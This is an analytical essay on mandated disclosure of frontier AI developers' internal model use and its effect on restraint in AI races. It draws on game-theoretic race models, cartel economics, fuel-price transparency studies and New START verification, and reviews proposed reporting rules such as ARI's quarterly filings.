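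The same access let METR challenge Anthropic's own account. METR read a private version of the August Risk Report before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator with inside access can correct a company's description of its internal models, although the correction came 113 days after 15 July.

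Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how much AI research AI systems do. Using several organisations should help, because one that depends less on Anthropic's goodwill might publish what another would leave out. Evaluators with this access would detect most ways of diluting a report, but only at companies that agree to host them.

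### Power and computing as outside evidence

Even if a company admits no evaluators, rivals can estimate how much electricity its data centres use from satellite images, building permits and utility records, none of which the company fully controls. A large new data centre is hard to hide. These estimates show how much computing the company could do, but little about what it uses the computing for.

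Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, compare two imaginary disclosures. A company that is not pacing uses 66% of its computing for research on new capabilities, while a pacing company uses 20% for this research and 51% to serve customers. Both could draw the same amount of power, so a rival that monitored only electricity use would be no more likely to flag the company that is not pacing than the one that is.

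Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to log every task their chips perform, including its type, user and model, and to publish the totals. They argue that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to disguise research as something else. They think further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

An error of that size could still matter, because some leading models now need so little computing. If the 6% error applied to all of a company's computing, a company with a gigawatt of capacity could hide 60 megawatts. That would power about 43,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, assuming each uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together, the chips would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 68 days. By Kaplan's figures, that many operations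 is more than enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026.

backslashN sees Anthropic's figures as bad news for any agreement that relies on checking computing power. Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next very large training run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. On the hidden chips in the example, a run of that size would take almost three years, so checks on computing could still expose an attempt to train the very largest models in secret.

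## When more disclosure weakens restraint

Computing logs, satellite images and embedded evaluators would all give rivals more information about each other. In the models discussed so far, more accurate public information about conduct has helped tacit restraint or made no difference. In other models it can weaken restraint, and some real cartels have deliberately withheld information from their own members. Only some of the reasons for this apply to reports on internal AI models.

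### Waiting for a rival to stop first

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop at full speed until they stop permanently. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

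Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The news arrives at a rate ω, called the detection rate, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls behind while its rival keeps creating risk. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

If detection is fast, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may race briefly past the ceiling. The reward for stopping second is the extra progress a firm makes before it learns that its rival has stopped, which shrinks in proportion to 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. While both firms race, both lose value at a steady rate. Under some conditions on profits and risk, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is therefore at most of order 1/ω, so doubling an already fast detection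 rate roughly halves the bound.

Faster detection can do harm when a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm is either rational or a "crazy" type that races forever. Among AI developers, the crazy type could represent a company that sees no danger or a government project that ignores profit. Trust is the chance that each firm gives to its rival being rational, and it has three zones:

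- With low trust, no firm ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Rational firms may all stop immediately, or nobody may ever stop.
- With high trust, a firm that expects its rival to hold out does better by stopping first. This limits the chance that two rational firms race forever. If the odds of rationality are twice the level at which this zone begins, the chance is at most one in four.

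One of the paper's examples sets the odds of rationality at 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare a rational firm's options at that level of trust, with payoffs measured relative to current profit.

| Average delay (1/ω) | Stop now, if a rational rival does the same | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first, and wait for a rational rival to notice | Race forever |
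|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, two rational firms can both stop immediately, because neither gains by waiting. Waiting would protect a firm from stopping while a crazy rival keeps racing, but if the rival is rational, the firm would run a high risk of disaster before it found out. A delay of 1 makes waiting less risky, so each firm waits for the other. Neither stops, because stopping first would leave it worse off than racing forever. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls to 0.5.

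Fast detection therefore restores restraint only partly, and in a different form, with one firm leading and the other following. At a delay of 0.5, the paper's bound still allows a 90% chance that two rational firms race forever, and even with immediate detection it allows a 30% chance.

In this example, average delays between about 0.56 and 2.3 units of time are harmful. If one unit is a year, that range is 7 to 28 months, and quarterly reports would be fast enough to avoid it. If one unit is three months, the range is about seven weeks to seven months, and a law that cut the average delay from nine months to three would eliminate the early-stopping equilibrium without making it worthwhile to go first.

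The harm also requires a great deal of distrust. With these numbers, it occurs only if each firm thinks its rival has roughly a 7% to 12% chance of being rational. Above that range, as detection gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before waiting becomes attractive. Hassabis and Amodei probably trust each other more than this, so the argument seems more relevant to an American developer facing a Chinese one.

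Real developers can also resume work after a pause, which should make stopping first less risky. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming could lead them to stop well before the ceiling, but could also keep them racing past it.

### Knowing how close a rival is

A report can also do harm by revealing how capable a developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winning team's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus that team's safety level. A high μ means that capability matters more than cutting safety in deciding who wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster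 at 0 and a rival's success at 1−e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds losing.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the top two. The leader sets its safety level at the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the team behind could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

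If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and only weak ones take risks. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. When μ is large, it is less likely that all teams are weak than that the top two are close in capability, so keeping capabilities private is safer. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If both teams know both |
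|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The second row shows an exception, where openness between the teams is safer than privacy because enmity is low and capability matters less. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but a developer that tests its own models can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams need an agreement.

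In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their "decisiveness" parameter, m, determines how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When m is low, cutting corners gains a team little, so teams take fewer risks. Risk-taking falls most when two teams know they are level, because that is when they would otherwise cut the most corners.

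Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is decisive enough. In the paper's main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, the threshold is a decisiveness (m) of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 65% chance of winning.

The paper compares the model with Cold War races. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, it showed publicly how close a rival it was, and the United States sped up its own delayed programme. In the missile race, by contrast, Soviet leaders exaggerated a lead that the Americans could not check. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Public information seems to have made the first race worse, but it would probably have calmed the second. The paper uses these cases to illustrate the model,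 and four hand-picked examples are too few to test it.

Even a large gap between rivals doesn't always make a race less dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap increases the danger in the same model, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

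If AI developers published their scores on a test of automated research, a company that learned it was far behind might give up on winning, while one that learned it was level with its rivals might drop its precautions. Decisiveness probably rises as models do more of the research, since a small lead can then grow by itself. That would make capability scores more dangerous to publish when internal models matter most. This risk also supports METR's decision not to rank the four companies it examined.

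### How people behave when they can see a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a visible rival. They recruited participants online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each pair played two companies in a technology race. In every round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

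If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was highest for a player who always chose Unsafe, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

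In a race of average length, two participants who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at the lowest risk, 27 at the middle risk and 7 at the highest. Yet from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at the lowest risk and 56% of the time at each of the other two.

The preregistered comparison showed practically no difference between the 60% and 90% treatments (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, also didn't predict what they did. The 10% treatment differed from the other two by a d of about 0.3, but the researchers added it after seeing the earlier results, and more of its participants came from South Africa.

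The main findings come from exploratory analysis. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when their rival had just chosen it. This may be partly because some pairs took more risks throughout. The preregistered statistical model allows for such differences between pairs. In that model, after a participant had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were only 1.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe, and the effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

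The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (p = 0.048). The effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead taking more risks.

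Participants could all see their rival's last move, earnings, risk and position, so the experiment can't show whether hiding any of these would have led them to choose more safely. It does suggest that they copied a rival's risky move more reliably than they reacted to being behind. Trigger strategies rely on players answering a rival's risky move in this way.

### Releasing evidence in batches

The timing of a report matters as well as its contents. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, analyze partners who see only imperfect signals of each other's conduct. If the partners are patient enough, they can cooperate more when signals are held back and released together than when each is released as soon as it arrives.

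In the two-developer example, with the alarm used earlier (q = 0.5 and p = 0.1), false alarms reduce the average payoff of developers that punish each other simultaneously from 3 to at most 2.5 per period. Suppose instead that a monitor publishes the alarms only after every second period, and that the developers race only if both periods produced an alarm. Honest developers then have a 1% chance of triggering a race in each pair of periods, and a breach in one of the two periods raises this to 5%.

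Because punishment is now rarer, it has to be harsher to deter a breach. But false alarms reduce payoffs by 0.5 every two periods instead of every period, so very patient developers can average about 2.75 per period. The discount factor needed to deter a breach rises from 0.77 to 0.97, so impatient developers would be worse off.

Batching works only if the developers don't know what the monitor has recorded. If they learned that the first period had produced no alarm, each would know it could race in the second without being punished. A developer that writes its own quarterly summary knows what has been recorded, so California's schedule doesn't provide the benefit of batching. An outside evaluator might provide it by keeping its findings from the company until publication, but that would be hard for someone who works with the company's staff every day.

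Delaying reports is also more dangerous when a hidden lead is permanent, which is why Fudenberg and Koh's other model has a critical lag. In the batching example, a breach brings only one period of extra profit, not a lasting lead. If AI developers can keep a lead they gain in secret, the argument for prompt reports looks stronger than the one for batches.

### Helping a rival choose when to cheat

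Several European cartels avoided learning their members' individual sales. In the cartel for isostatic graphite, an industrial material, the firms passed around a calculator and each secretly entered its own figure, so everyone saw only the total. Other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. These cartels were already breaking the law, so their secrecy is hard to explain as an effort to comply with it.

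Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, distinguish three effects of sharing more information. Sharing makes cheating easier to detect and helps the cartel set prices that suit current conditions, but it also helps a member choose the most profitable time and place to cheat.

In the paper's main model, each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others. A firm always notices if another enters its market, and it doesn't need to know about foreign markets to set its own prices. Detailed data therefore doesn't help the cartel and only shows members which foreign market is booming and worth invading, so the firms need more patience to keep to the agreement. The paper's examples of real cartels fit this explanation, though the statistical evidence is weak.

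*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) describes a bidding cartel that used secrecy in a similar way. When the cartel worried that the members who were supposed to lose might defect, it hid the planned winning bid from them so that they couldn't be sure of undercutting it.

A rival could similarly learn from an AI developer's reports when racing would help it most. For example, when OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold, a competitor that wanted a lasting lead could have seen this as the best moment to speed up.

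The risk that disclosure weakens restraint seems smaller for now than the risk that rivals know too little. The cartel result assumes that members would notice a breach even without the extra information, but rivals usually can't see when a developer speeds up its internal work. Sugaya and Wolitzky also give examples with all three effects, in which the best amount of information increases as firms become more patient.

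### How these results fit with Kandori's theorem

These models are consistent with Kandori's theorem that a more informative public signal can only enlarge the set of payoffs players can sustain, because each model drops a different assumption behind it.

| Model | Assumption that differs |
|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Stopping is permanent, and firms don't know whether their rival would ever stop, so the same game does not repeat |
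| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | There is only one race, and the information concerns fixed capabilities instead of past conduct |
| Pearce and colleagues | The date on which players receive the signals changes, as well as what the signals contain |
| Sugaya and Wolitzky | Firms receive private signals, and in the main model market conditions change |

The theorem assumes that players can ignore extra detail in a public signal. That assumption fails when the detail is useful to a player considering a breach, such as which market is booming or that the last period produced no alarm. The other players can't stop that player from using the information. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the information stayed the same throughout.

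### Publishing capability or only pace

Legislators could therefore keep a developer's capability confidential while making its conduct public. An embedded evaluator could examine the company's test scores and computing records in confidence, then publish only whether the company had kept to the pace it had announced. Rivals could base a trigger strategy on that verdict without learning how close the race was or what the company was struggling with.

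Developers may still need to know something about each other's capabilities. In the pacing equilibrium of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader stops to let its rival catch up, so it has to know the size of its lead. Anthropic's promises to delay also depend on how close its competitors are. An evaluator might meet this need by reporting only whether a model has passed an agreed safety threshold.

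An evaluator would struggle to publish capabilities only when the news would be calming. If it announced large gaps and stayed silent about small ones, rivals would soon learn that silence meant a close race. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, find that an intermediary trying to maximise a cartel's profit does best with "upper censorship", which means revealing the state of the market up to a cutoff and, above that, revealing only that the cutoff has been passed. Applied to AI, this would mean publishing routine figures but, when racing is most tempting, concealing exactly how much a developer could gain from it.

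A verdict on pace would also require a common measure of pace that is much more precise than METR's estimate for Anthropic, because a pass or fail would hide the uncertainty. Rivals might work out a company's capability from its announced pace and its last public model, although they would learn less from this than from current test scores.

Even so, a verdict on pace seems better for developers that are close together, provided rivals trust the evaluator. California's law doesn't require such a verdict.

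## What mandated disclosure did in other markets and in arms control

Nobody has measured whether SB 53 or any other AI reporting law makes developers hold back. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its most relevant reports are confidential. The nearest evidence comes from nuclear arms control and from markets where a government made competitors disclose their prices. Buyers are harmed when sellers avoid undercutting each other, because prices stay high, but restraint between AI developers is the intended result. A price-disclosure rule that raised prices is therefore an encouraging precedent here.

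### Concrete prices in Denmark

Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to publish list prices but give customers confidential discounts averaging at least a quarter of the list price. In October 1993, the competition authority decided to publish the prices customers paid, hoping that builders would shop around. It collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 production sites in three regions. The figures covered the first month of each quarter and came out about three months later.

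Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that average prices then rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. They argue that producers competed less hard because they could now see when a rival undercut them. The timing fits this explanation, since the authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994 and prices around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, jumped by 20–25% between April and July. Producers' prices there had differed from the average by up to 30%, but the differences shrank to 2–4%.

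The study has no comparison group. The authority would not share its earlier price data, and there were no public figures for other regions, so Albaek and colleagues tried to rule out other causes of the price increase. Construction was recovering, but producers made less concrete in 1994 than in 1991 and had plenty of spare capacity. Cement became cheaper and wages hardly moved. Prices also rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority covered only half the production sites, and in Northern Jutland, where the producers had few close rivals to watch. This regional pattern supports the researchers' explanation, although they interpreted it after the fact. The authority stopped publishing the prices in December 1996.

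The Danish figures were slow to appear. If a producer had started discounting in February 1994, the discount would first have shown up in the April prices, which came out on 5 July, five months after the discounting began. Quarterly reports on internal AI models could easily be as fast, if rivals could read them.

### Fuel prices in Chile

In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The website covered the Santiago region in March and the whole country by July, so stations that had joined could be compared with stations that had not. The Danish study had no such comparison group. In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2019) used data from six cities to estimate that disclosure raised stations' margins by about 9%. Leaving out any one city gave estimates between 8% and 11%.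 But the stations in the sample joined in only four groups, so there were far fewer independent comparisons than stations.

In Luco's model, sellers always discover a rival's price cut, but only after a delay. Let C be a seller's profit per year when all of them keep prices high, D its profit while it secretly undercuts the others, and N its profit once they find out and compete. If sellers discount future profits at rate r, rearranging the model's condition shows that they can keep prices high as long as the delay is no longer than

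ln[(D−N)/(D−C)] / r

With the payoffs used earlier for AI developers (D = 5, C = 3 and N = 1) and a discount rate of 10% a year, the limit is almost seven years. Real sellers are less patient and miss some price cuts, but the formula may help explain why five-month-old prices could be recent enough in Denmark. An AI developer that raced in secret might keep a lead after its rivals found out. If that lead raised N from 1 to 2.8, the limit would fall to about eleven months. If it raised N to 3 or more, no report would be fast enough.

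Drivers could use the Chilean website too. Margins rose by around 12% in the poorest areas but fell by about 4% in the richest, where drivers searched more for low prices. The link between searching and margins is only a correlation, but it fits the model, in which well-informed customers push prices down.

### Germany's opposite result

Since September 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change immediately to a central database, which supplies the data to phone apps. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) estimates that the rule reduced petrol prices by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. It compares German stations with French ones, weighted so that their prices before the rule followed the German ones. Montag puts the fall in petrol prices at four to six cents a litre, which is large compared with a typical margin of about ten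 cents.

German sellers learned little from the rule. The big fuel companies already had their stations check local competitors' prices several times a day. Drivers had known much less, so they learned the most. Prices fell further for petrol than for diesel, whose buyers drive more and had already paid closer attention to prices.

Other estimates are smaller. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) found that prices fell by two to three cents a litre, and *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* (Horvath) found that margins fell by one to two cents. A comparison across 27 European countries found that prices rose. Most of the evidence points to lower prices, but the estimated effect depends partly on the comparison group.

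An Australian case suggests that sellers do not always compete less when they all have more information. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found that competition weakened after one fuel company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. They argue that a company that cannot see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own.

### What carries over from prices to AI models

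Before disclosure, AI developers' internal work is hidden from rivals, as discounts were in Denmark. Rival sellers in Germany could already see each other's pump prices, so reports have more room to support restraint among AI developers than they did in the German fuel market. Customers also cannot shop around for an unreleased model. But investors might read public reports, and if they moved their money from a developer that was pacing to one that was racing, they would add to the pressure to race, much as German drivers pushed sellers to cut prices.

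The larger difference is in what the reports contain. A price is an exact number that an official can check against an invoice or a fuel pump, and it is the conduct that rivals want to monitor. An internal-use summary is only indirect evidence of a developer's pace, and officials have no similar record to check it against.

Albaek and colleagues explain why the concrete producers' own trade association could not have done the authority's job. A member giving secret discounts would also have had a reason to misreport its prices, so nobody could have trusted the figures without costly checks. (The authority would probably have objected as well.) California's summaries have the same weakness, since developers report on themselves.

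### Counting warheads under New START

Arms control is a closer parallel to pacing, because the rivals accept monitoring to restrain each other. The New START treaty, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead.

New START required the United States and Russia to declare their deployed warheads twice a year, both in total and at each missile and submarine base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The figures could arrive up to 30 days after each six-month period, so with these declarations alone, a change could have gone unreported for seven months. The countries therefore also notified each other when a missile moved or went in or out of service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite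 Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* counts 17,516 notifications by 2019, including about 1,100 in the latest six-month period, or six a day. SB 53 requires no such notice when a developer starts using a new model internally.

Each country could also carry out 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of them, the host declared the number of warheads on every missile at a base, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide sensitive details, as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were (Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*).

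These checks were much better at exposing large frauds than small ones. If a country had understated the warheads on 5% of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 40% chance of finding at least one false figure. At 1%, the chance would have been only 10%. Missing a small fraud was tolerable because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of this size, whereas a single hidden AI model could matter a great deal.

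### What happened when the reports stopped

Both countries halted inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It stopped sending data and notifications but said it would keep to the limits. In response, the United States withheld its own data from March and its notifications from June.

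American confidence in Russia's compliance fell in stages. Inspections had stopped by the end of 2022, but data were still arriving, and the State Department judged that Russia was probably under the warhead limit (Air & Space Forces Magazine). For 2024, with neither inspections nor data, the department could not tell whether Russia had complied. It was highly confident that there had been no large breach, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for part of the year. It also acknowledged that full reporting would not have removed all the uncertainty.

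Both countries therefore seem to have kept restraining their warhead numbers after they stopped exchanging reports, at least through 2024. Satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large breach, and the United States responded to the missing information by withholding its own, not by starting a build-up. This offers only limited hope for tacit restraint, because the United States regarded the limits as legally binding throughout, and neither country could have gained much by secretly adding a few warheads.

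Russia had offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 before the United States had responded (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In late September, the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* describes both countries as seemingly poised to deploy more weapons. It is too early to tell whether they will hold back now that they have neither a treaty nor reports.

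### When monitoring exposes a side to attack

Monitoring can also fail because the side that submits to it gives too much away. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that could arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. An agreement deters cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance per period that secret arming succeeds, and k is the cost of secret arming. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were punished, and S is the two states' combined savings from the agreement. τ is the probability of detecting arming that has not yet succeeded, since arming becomes visible once it succeeds. The faster secret arming works and the more the cheating state would gain from it, the closer the monitoring usually has to be.

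This inequality sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspectors may learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing useful to the other side, states could always agree on enough of them, however tempting it was to cheat.

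Iraq shows how badly weapons inspections can go. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

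An AI developer that was pacing could likewise turn away an evaluator to protect its research methods. Rivals that treated every refusal as a sign of racing would raise the false-alarm probability. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that developers worry about revealing too much.

Between the world wars, the great powers were able to limit battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on air forces failed because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military aircraft. Verifying those limits would have required inspecting the factories, which Britain opposed partly because inspections would have revealed its low stocks of war material. A large AI data centre is also hard to hide, but, as with an aircraft factory, it is hard to tell what it is being used for.

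The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows that better-designed monitoring can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided it could not accept them at its own sites, and the negotiators settled on narrower ones. At one production site, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The pass-or-fail verdict on pace discussed earlier would similarly limit what rivals learn.

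Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by revealing only whether a state had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. Existing organisations such as METR might play this role for AI developers, although a developer might worry that evaluators would later join a competitor.

The history fits the theory well, but it is not a strong test because Coe and Vaynman selected the cases and inferred the negotiators' motives from documents. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of global military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

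### How AI reports compare

The table sets California's internal-use summary beside the price rules and New START.

| Case | Frequency | Parties | What they report | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Quarterly, about three months late | Three owners of the four main sites around Aarhus | Prices paid | Authority collected invoice prices |
| Chilean fuel | Within 15 minutes of a change | Four main fuel companies and many stations | Pump prices | Officials can check the pump |
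| German fuel | Immediately after a change | Many stations | Pump prices | Officials can check the pump |
| New START | Data twice a year, with notifications in between | Two countries | Numbers and locations of weapons | Inspections and satellites |
| California's internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every large frontier developer | Assessments of catastrophic risk | No routine check |

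The summary's main weaknesses are that rivals cannot read it and that it might contain nothing to count. Its frequency matters less, since less frequent reports appear to have been enough in Denmark. Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to a warhead because officials can count chips and operations, but the count alone would not show how much of the computing went to AI research.

The number of developers is another disadvantage. New START had two parties, so each knew whom to suspect. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) finds that having more sellers made disclosure more likely to increase competition in the German fuel market. Incomplete coverage may also matter. Danish prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where half the production sites did not have to disclose their prices. AI reporting laws leave out some Chinese developers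 and probably government laboratories.

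## Proposed disclosure rules for internal deployment

Several groups have proposed rules that would give officials more information than California's internal-use summary does. Some would require figures on how developers use their internal models. Few of the proposals would let rivals read the reports.

### What developers could report

Training computation is an obvious candidate for disclosure because the state laws already use it to determine which developers they cover, but companies rarely publish it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 the year before, and found that training computation was among the subjects they were most secretive about.

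However, the computation figure is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Kaplan's December essay on measuring capabilities attributes most of their recent growth to better algorithms. If Nesov's guess of a threefold gain in training efficiency in 2026 is right, a developer that kept its computation constant would appear to have made no progress, even though it had gained as much as it once would have by tripling its computation.

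The total computing power a developer uses for research would be more informative than the amount used for any one model. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a developer cannot reduce the total by splitting its work among many small training runs.

Capability-index scores measure results, so they include the gains from better algorithms. But METR needed about a year of scores to estimate Anthropic's acceleration, and a quarterly estimate would be much less certain. Published scores would also show rivals how close the race is, which can lead them to take more risks.

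The share of research that AI does might rise before test scores do, but a high share doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is racing. Suppose a developer gives half of its research computing to autonomous AI, divided equally between safety and new capabilities, then changes the split to one-fifth safety and four-fifths capabilities. AI now does 60% more work on capabilities, but its share of all research is still half. Developers would therefore have to report the types of research separately, with safeguards against the mislabelling that Dean and Larsen expect.

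The date of first internal use would be the easiest fact to report. If a law had required notice within four business days, Anthropic would have had to report Mythos Preview by 2 March 2026, 36 days before it announced the model. Officials could check the date against the company's access logs. A single date would tell rivals little, because a developer that is pacing also replaces its models, but they could learn something from the time between models. The law would have to define "new model" carefully, or a developer could avoid reporting a model by describing it as an update of the last one.

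### ARI's quarterly filings on automated research

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), had already described such a scheme in detail, adapted from the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

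A developer would file figures every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research. It would have to report any material change between filings within four business days of discovering it. The main figure would be the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four categories. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but only as a supplement, because these are harder to audit.

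Each filing would also describe how well people oversee this work, including the share of AI output they review. A fall in that share could indicate that output has grown. If people review 20% of the output and the output then doubles without any extra review, the share falls to 10%. The share could also fall because a developer moved reviewers to other work, so rivals would need to read it alongside the computing figures.

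ARI would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so a well-funded company with no customers could not avoid the rule for lack of revenue, as it might in California. The filings would describe the company's research as a whole, so once one large model brought a developer under the rule, the work of its smaller models should count too. This would reduce the problem that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the computing threshold.

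If rivals received the filings, the four-day deadline would let pacing survive at a much lower hazard than quarterly reports would. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh with a time unit of one year, the hazard must be at least 0.74 for pacing to survive with quarterly reports, but only 0.52 with a delay of six days, the longest that four business days normally take. With a time unit of three months, the minimum falls from 0.96 to 0.58.

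ARI's proposal would keep the filings confidential. The government would publish a yearly report on the industry as a whole, whose totals could not show which company had sped up. The public would get company summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. If those summaries included the share of AI work that people review, rivals would have at least one figure for each developer.

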